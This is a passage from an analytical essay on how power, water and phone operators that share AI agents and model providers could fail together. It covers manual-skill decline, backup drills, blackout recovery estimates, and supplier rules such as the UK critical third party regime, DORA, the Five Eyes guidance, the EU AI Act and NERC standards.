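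The data centre would probably keep running after the line failed. Diesel generators at data centres typically run for 24 to 48 hours, depending on fuel, according to *Spain and Portugal hit by massive power outage* (BeBeez, 2025). Beck Peccoz reports that all but one of Spain's main data centres stayed up. But filling stations had no power, and traffic jams blocked fuel trucks. Staff at a small data centre in Madrid drained fuel from their own cars and had enough left for 20 minutes when power returned. A water company needed a police escort to get a tanker to its operations centre. If the blackout had lasted three days, more data centres might have shut down.

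The line is also easier to restore than the data centre because telephone equipment needs relatively little power. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts would use all the power supplied in two to four of the first reconnection steps, and hospitals and water pumps need that power too. The grid company should therefore find out in advance which telephone exchanges its line passes through and put them near the top of its reconnection list.

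Running the model in a distant region would protect it from the blackout but would not protect the communications line between it and the control room. A smaller model on site could run on the control room's generator and would not need that line.

A simple formula shows how much the loss of the agent matters. Suppose the recovery would take W hours with the agent throughout, the agent is lost after B hours, and engineers alone work at a fraction s of the normal speed. If B is less than W, the blackout lasts

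B + (W − B)/s

If W is 12 hours, the blackout lasts this long:

| Agent available for | Engineers alone at full speed | At half speed | At a tenth of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 12 hours | 20 hours | 84 hours |
| 8 hours | 12 hours | 16 hours | 48 hours |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |

If engineers working alone reach only a tenth of the normal speed, doubling the battery life to eight hours still leaves a two-day blackout. Training them to reach half the normal speed shortens it to 20 hours, even with the original batteries. The formula probably understates the harm of a long blackout, because other equipment also runs out of fuel over time.

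### Why manual skills fade

Manual operation is the usual fallback, but people may be much slower at it after years of relying on automation. Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, writing mainly about factories and other plants where people watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. People then lose the easy work, which gave them practice for the hard work. Physical skills fade without use, and people are slower to recall knowledge they seldom need. But when someone has to take over, the situation is usually abnormal and requires more skill than normal operation.

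The loss of manual skills may go unnoticed while people who worked before automation are still on staff. Bainbridge warned that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later staff would never acquire those skills. A grid company could run successful drills for ten years and then do badly once its older engineers had retired.

People also need to know what the system is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but an engineer who takes over from a failed agent doesn't get that time. Engineers also can't stay alert just by watching the agent, since experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour.

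Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs people to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, supported by earlier studies, and doesn't measure how quickly skills fade. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the problems remained.

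Manual work is too slow for some failures, however. During the 2025 blackout, Spain's grid operator was manually switching its shunt reactors, which lower the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32 and that staff couldn't connect the rest in time. The first big group of generators disconnected at 12:32:57, and 24 seconds later Spain had lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. People can restore a grid over many hours, but they can't act fast enough to stop a collapse like this one. Stopping one requires automatic equipment at the substation, which also doesn't have to wait for a distant AI model.

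### Measured skill loss

The best-known recent measurement comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

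Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before exposure to AI and 22.4% of 648 patients after, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* puts the 95% confidence interval for the drop at 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

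The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier unaided rate. Since the AI was supposed to raise detection, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or doctors may have become less attentive both with and without the AI.

If the AI did cause the decline, occasional practice may not be enough to prevent it. Nearly half of the later examinations in the study were done without AI, and most operators would probably keep up far less manual practice than that. A similar decline among engineers would also make an agent look more beneficial if operators compared repair times with the agent to engineers' unaided times after they had come to rely on it, rather than to their unaided times before they used it.

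An April 2026 paper has a similar finding in its title, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. No comparable study seems to have measured AI's effect on pilots or on the staff of power, phone or water companies. Finding an adenoma on a screen is also quite different from restarting a grid, so we can't use the Polish figures to predict how much slower a control room would become.

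### Practice, staff and paper copies

Suppose a water company has 240 faults a year and five engineers, who each deal with 48. If an agent takes over 90% of the faults, each engineer is left with about five, probably the strangest ones. The company could give engineers one in five of the faults the agent would otherwise handle, to fix without its help, which would raise each engineer's total to about 13. Those repairs would be slower, so the company would choose faults that can safely wait.

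Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or use simulators where that is impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended using them to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses.

Drills should remove the agent and whatever would fail with it. If engineers lose the agent but keep their phones, passwords and online manuals, the drill would not test most of what went wrong at Rogers. Xona Partners took the missing backup links as a sign that Rogers had not thoroughly practised its disaster plan. An operator could also make its own estimate of s by timing the same exercise with and without the agent.

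Equipment also needs regular testing. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some Spanish and Portuguese units supposedly capable of a black start failed to start. According to Digital Substation, the European investigation calls for mandatory tests every three years, or after significant changes to voltage controls or protection systems. emergenCITY's *What happens to the Internet when the power goes out* reports that a disrupted fallback affected global data traffic more severely than the blackout itself.

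Staff also need a way to find each other. SIM cards from a competitor would have helped at Rogers, but not in Spain, where the other phone networks failed too. The Spanish internet exchange ESpanix, where Beck Peccoz works, had a satellite phone but nobody to call, because every other phone was offline. Under its new plan, executives go to the data centre if the power fails and staff use the customer website if the phones fail, so nobody has to make a call to start either arrangement.

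Engineers need written procedures they can open without the network, on paper or on a laptop in the control room. These should include the restart order, a map of the system, emergency passwords and the location of keys. The documents can go out of date if an agent keeps the only current map and incident notes in its own memory, so the operator should regularly export both, along with the record of any unfinished repair.

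Emergency passwords and separate connections give attackers another way in. A password in a sealed envelope in a guarded room is safer than a permanent remote login, but it helps only if someone is close enough to open the envelope. A grid company can afford to keep people on site overnight, but a small water company might have to share an on-call engineer with nearby water companies.

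## Rules for suppliers that many operators share

An operator can prepare to lose its own AI agent, but it can't easily prepare for its neighbours losing theirs at the same time, because it sees only its own contracts. It doesn't know how many other companies depend on the same model, or how many of them plan to phone the same on-call engineers. The model provider may not know either. When an operator buys a finished agent, the provider's customer is the agent's maker, so the provider may never learn that its model is used to run a water network.

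Even an operator with this information would have too little reason to act on it. Take the earlier example of twenty operators that share one provider, with harm that grows with the square of the number failing together. When all twenty fail, the total harm is 400 units, or 20 each. If one of them had used a separate supplier, the other nineteen would have suffered 361 units, or 19 each. That operator's decision to share therefore adds 39 units of harm, but it bears only 20 of them. If a separate supplier cost it the equivalent of 30 units per joint failure, the operator would be 10 units better off sharing, while the region as a whole would be 9 units worse off. Real operators bear an even smaller share of the harm, because most of the harm from a blackout falls on their customers.

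### Critical third parties in British finance

Banks depended on a few cloud companies before AI agents existed, and finance now has the most developed rules for such suppliers. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of these outside systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

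Ten firms accounted for 43% of the systems in the survey, so the 53% may describe heavy users better than typical firms. The 53% also doesn't show how many firms share a supplier. The 2024 edition gave some idea of this, because the three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all those that firms named. There is no comparable figure for infrastructure.

Britain's answer is to designate some suppliers as critical third parties, meaning companies whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. Designation has three steps:

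1. The financial regulators recommend a supplier to the Treasury.
2. If the Treasury sees merit in the case, it writes to the supplier, which starts a three-month period, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*.
3. The Treasury decides, and if the answer is yes, it makes a regulation that names the company.

HM Treasury (2024) expected each case to take about six months. The legal test is whether a failure could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it.

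A designated supplier must map the people, technology and subcontractors that its critical services need. It must regularly test whether it could keep disruption within a set limit in severe but plausible scenarios, and rehearse its incident plan with a sample of its customers. It also sends the regulators a yearly self-assessment and reports serious incidents to them and to the affected customers. The regulators can demand information and order changes.

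These rules took effect in January 2025, but they bind a supplier only after the Treasury designates it (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, 2026). They bound nobody until July 2026, when the Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A second round on November 17 brought the total to nine, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

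Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. A parliamentary committee had asked the Treasury to designate major AI providers by the end of 2026, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. The regime may still cover some models indirectly, because the designated cloud providers host many of them and Google's cloud business sells Gemini. But the regulators oversee only the services they consider systemic, and the Treasury's announcements don't make clear whether those include hosted AI models.

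### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires each financial firm to keep a register of its technology contracts and give it to its regulator. The register must include the subcontractors behind the firm's most important functions. European authorities combine the registers to find suppliers that many firms depend on. They designate a supplier as critical if its failure would do widespread harm and firms would struggle to replace it.

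One of the European authorities then oversees each critical supplier. It can inspect the supplier and recommend changes, and it can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover if the supplier withholds information. The supplier can decline a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks suspend their use of the service. Financial firms are responsible for much of the testing. At least every three years, the largest must hire specialists to attack their live systems, including those that suppliers run for them.

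Linklaters counted 19 designated suppliers in July 2026. The authorities' first list, from November 2025, includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. It also includes the phone carriers Deutsche Telekom and Orange, because banks depend on them. A bank's register may therefore list Deutsche Telekom, but it probably won't list the Gemini model that helps maintain the carrier's radio masts.

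### The Five Eyes guidance

Infrastructure has nothing as developed as this. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let regulators designate critical suppliers to sectors such as energy, water and transport. The main official document on AI agents is the May 2026 guidance by Australia's cyber security agency and its four counterparts in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

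ASD's ACSC and its counterparts advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them unrestricted access to critical systems. Until security practices and tests for agents mature, organisations should put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. They should give an agent little access at first, widen it in phases, and keep an earlier version of the agent to return to. The agent should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. People should decide in advance which actions need approval, instead of leaving that to the agent.

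The guidance does not define a low-risk task, which leaves operators much room to interpret the term. It lists system resets among the actions that should need human approval, but restarting one web service might or might not count as a reset. The restart would be low-risk for an online shop but not for an emergency call centre. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes matching the level of human oversight to each infrastructure sector, based on the task's complexity, its risk and the severity of the possible consequences. But a single level for a whole sector would be too crude, because one water company's agent might work on both its billing server and its pumps.

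The supplier advice in the Five Eyes guidance is about protecting one organisation. It recommends checking where each component comes from, keeping a list of trusted components and allowing only approved versions. It does not cover how many other organisations use the same supplier, or what would happen if they all lost it at once. The guidance also recommends that several agents agree before a moderately risky action, but not that those agents run on different models, even though copies of one model could easily approve the same mistake.

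All of this is advice, so an operator can ignore it without a penalty.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which will be binding, treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is, roughly, a part whose failure could endanger people or property. An agent that adjusts the pressure in a gas network could qualify, but one that restarts a billing server probably wouldn't. The Act's preamble also excludes tools meant only for cybersecurity.

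The maker of a high-risk system must assess its risks, document its design, test its accuracy and robustness, and build it to keep logs and let people stop it. The operator must assign trained staff to oversee the system and must keep its logs for at least six months. If the system causes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, the disruption must be reported to the authorities within two days. Few outages are irreversible, so even a day without phone service might not meet that definition.

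These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They generally won't apply to a system put on the market before that date unless its maker later changes the design significantly. An agent that a grid company installs in mid-2027 could be exempt from them for years.

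The duties also apply to each system separately. If forty operators bought agents from ten makers that all used the same model, every maker could comply without anyone having to identify the shared model. Makers must register high-risk infrastructure systems with national authorities, but they don't have to list which operators use a system or whose model it runs on.

Separate duties, such as reporting serious incidents, already apply to companies that provide the most advanced models. When the European Commission decides which models these are, it can consider how widely businesses use them. The Act presumes a high impact once a model reaches 10,000 business users. The small model in the earlier example, which serves one country's water companies, would probably have far fewer.

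### North American grid standards

Grid companies in the United States and much of Canada have to follow reliability standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). No mandatory standard seems to deal specifically with AI agents, but several would apply to them.

NERC's cyber security standards cover equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. An agent that can open a circuit breaker would probably meet that test, while one that plans next month's maintenance would not. For their more important systems, grid companies must manage supplier risks, control suppliers' remote access and check that software updates are genuine. Checking updates would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because SolarWinds had signed the altered updates itself. The standards were mostly written for equipment that a company can locate and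 inspect, so they are a poor fit for a model in someone else's data centre. NERC has been working on changes for cloud services.

Another NERC standard is more relevant to shared suppliers. It requires that a company's main control centre and its backup not depend on each other for the functions they need to meet the reliability standards. If both used the same hosted agent, one provider failure would affect both. But the company would probably still comply if its staff could technically meet the standards without the agent, even if they had become very slow at doing so. A further standard requires certified people in control rooms, so a company can't simply replace them with an agent.

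These standards also apply company by company, and they leave out most local power lines, along with phone and water networks.

| Rules | Who has duties | Binding | Who checks how many operators or firms share a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties | Designated suppliers | Yes | Financial regulators |
| DORA | Financial firms and critical suppliers | Yes | European financial authorities |
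| Five Eyes guidance | Nobody | No | Nobody |
| AI Act, high-risk infrastructure systems | Makers and operators | From December 2027 | Nobody |
| NERC standards | Grid companies | Yes | Nobody |

### Naming AI a critical infrastructure sector

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the president add AI to them, including the companies that develop models, the data centres that run them and the makers of specialised chips. Under the proposal, a federal agency would lead efforts to protect the sector. The government would write security standards, share intelligence about threats, and list the companies whose failure would matter most.

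The proposal follows a test for new sectors from CISA, the US cyber security agency. The test requires that a sector provide a common function, that its disruption would cause debilitating harm, that existing rules not manage its risks well enough, and that it would benefit from coordination. Space systems were proposed for the same status but did not get it in 2024, partly because officials thought space overlapped too much with other sectors to be a separate one. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has no comparable regulator and has unusual weaknesses, such as poisoned training data. This addresses the lack of regulation but not the overlap with other sectors, which is at least as great for AI as for space.

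In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Johnson (2026) reports that Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects the government to designate at least the most advanced models as critical infrastructure one day, perhaps within an existing sector. Hayden also predicts that agencies will fight over jurisdiction. The report leaves open which agency should lead, but Jessica Maksimov, one of its authors, told Johnson that CISA makes the most sense because it already manages eight sectors. Designation would also give some very well-funded companies federal security services, often free of charge.

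For infrastructure operators, the biggest weakness of designation is that it mainly protects suppliers from attack. It would bring AI companies under a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, but that law covers unauthorised interference, so an accident like Amazon's October 2025 outage would probably not have to be reported. Designation would show which utilities depend on which model only if the people compiling the list of important companies asked the utilities. It also would not limit the government's power to take a model out of service, as the government did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

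### The Carnegie resilience agenda

In *Load-Bearing*, published in December 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, Pendleton and colleagues argue mainly for acting early. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber attacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues see the same pattern starting with AI. They want governments and companies to apply established methods of managing risky technology before the choices become too expensive to reverse, and they think current investment in AI is large enough to cover the extra cost.

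The case for acting early is strong when a decision is hard to undo, such as removing manual controls or letting experienced staff go. It is weaker for detailed technical rules. A rule written for the chatbots of 2023 would barely apply to agents that change routes and restart servers. A requirement to restore service within a set time without the model would probably stay useful for longer, because it doesn't depend on how the model works.

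Bob Kolasky, one of the three Carnegie authors, has also called for governments and companies to map and stress-test the systems that AI depends on. In *From Code to Concrete*, he warns that nobody understands well how far a failure in digital infrastructure could spread. He works for Exiger, which sells software for managing supply chain risks and could gain from more mapping. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, also wants resilience to be a central aim of US policy on AI security. Its report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026), draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The report is mainly about attackers who use AI, which is a different problem from many operators losing the same agent.

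### A register of dependence

A register like DORA's would fill the most obvious gap. Suppose a regulator asked forty water companies which agents they use, which model and cloud each agent runs on, what it may change, how long they could work safely without it, and who would help them. The regulator might find that the agents come from five makers but 26 companies rely on the same model. Nine of those 26 might be unable to work safely for a full day without their agents, and all nine might name the same contractor as their backup. No single company could have discovered this, and the regulator might only need to ask some of them to find another contractor.

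Collecting the answers would be harder than in finance. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many with only a few staff. Collecting the information from the agents' makers would be easier, since a handful of companies could report for thousands of customers. The makers may object that their customer lists and suppliers are trade secrets, and AWS and OpenAI already withhold some suppliers' names. A law could require makers to give the information only to the regulator.

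The register would also go out of date quickly. An Azure customer can change an agent's model on a settings page, so a yearly report could be wrong the next day. Automatic updates from the makers would help, but they would give the regulator a live, very sensitive database.

An attacker who stole this information would learn which provider to break into and which utilities would cope worst. Lee (2026) says in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that state-backed attackers are already mapping the systems that control physical equipment. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security for such systems. Attackers can already find some of the information in vendors' customer stories, but they can't find out there how long a particular water company could keep running without its agent.

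Regulation Tomorrow notes that in British finance, every designation of a supplier is automatically public because the Treasury makes it by regulation. Each bank's dependence on the supplier, however, stays confidential. For infrastructure, each sector's regulator could keep its operators' entries and pass only totals to a central body. A single break-in would then reveal less, but the central body might not see that the power company and the phone company in one city depend on the same model.

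### Joint failure exercises

A register can show that forty operators share a model, but not how well they would manage without it. The operators could test this by practising together without the model. North American grid companies already hold a large exercise, GridEx, every two years, in which hundreds of organisations respond to simulated attacks.

As with the N-1 rule, 40 water companies could each pass a test alone and still fail together. If they all lost their agents on the same day and each needed two contract engineers, they would need 80 in total, but the region might have 15. A joint exercise would reveal this shortage in the first hour, even if no company switched off its agent.

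The cheapest way to rehearse an outage is a discussion around a table, but it would miss problems such as expired passwords on a backup model. Providers could instead cut off a few volunteer operators for an hour at a quiet time, and include more as operators gain confidence. A live test could cause a real outage, so each operator would need a quick way to stop it. Even forty operators would be too few to show whether a second provider could take on all of the first one's customers, so the providers would have to test that with simulated traffic.

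The organisers should also run an exercise in which the model keeps working but gives bad advice. They could plant the same wrong diagnosis in practice systems at ten companies and time how long it takes for any of them to discuss it with each other. This may be the more useful exercise, because the companies would see no error message to show that they had a problem in common.

Exercises take staff away from other work. If each of the forty companies sent two people for eight hours, the total would be 640 staff hours. That is small for a region, but a company with five engineers would lose two of them for the day. A regulator could pay for replacements or let small companies take turns.

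### Required diversity and its cost

The most direct rule would limit how many operators can use the same model provider, as Geer and colleagues proposed in 2003 with a 50% limit for operating systems. The harm from such a limit depends on how much worse the alternative model is. Suppose the forty water companies have 9,600 faults a year, and the best model misdiagnoses 5% of them while the second-best misdiagnoses 8%. Moving half the companies to the second model would raise the number of wrong diagnoses from 480 to 624 a year, but an outage at one provider would stop twenty companies' agents instead of forty. The rule might not prevent shared errors, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

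Under a limit, someone must also make the awkward choice of which operators have to stop using the better model. The limit also guarantees customers to the second supplier, which then has less reason to improve.

A milder rule would require operators to be able to leave their model provider. DORA already requires financial firms to have exit plans for their most important technology services. A similar rule could make infrastructure operators show each year that they can switch to another model or to manual work within a set time. The rule could instead apply to the agent's maker. Form3, one of the British critical third parties, runs its payment service on several clouds at once. If an agent's maker kept two models tested and ready, thousands of small customers would benefit without testing anything themselves, although a fault in the agent software would still affect them all.

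Any of these rules could entrench large firms. Suppose compliance costs a provider $5 million a year. A provider with 1,000 infrastructure customers would spend $5,000 per customer, while one with 20 would spend $250,000. Small providers would leave the market, and operators would have fewer alternatives. The British approach reduces this problem by putting the heaviest duties only on the largest suppliers. British regulators have not yet settled who pays for the oversight, and Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that they are taking comments until January 19, 2027.

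Designation may also attract customers, since a cautious buyer could reasonably feel safer with a supplier that three regulators oversee. The British rules forbid suppliers from presenting their status as an endorsement, but buyers can still see it as one.

A fee that rose with a provider's share of infrastructure customers could counter this. In the example of the twenty operators, a fee of 19 units per joint failure would make each operator pay for the harm its choice causes the others, and operators with a cheap alternative would leave the provider first. A regulator would need the register before it could set such a fee, because it would have to know how many operators each provider serves.
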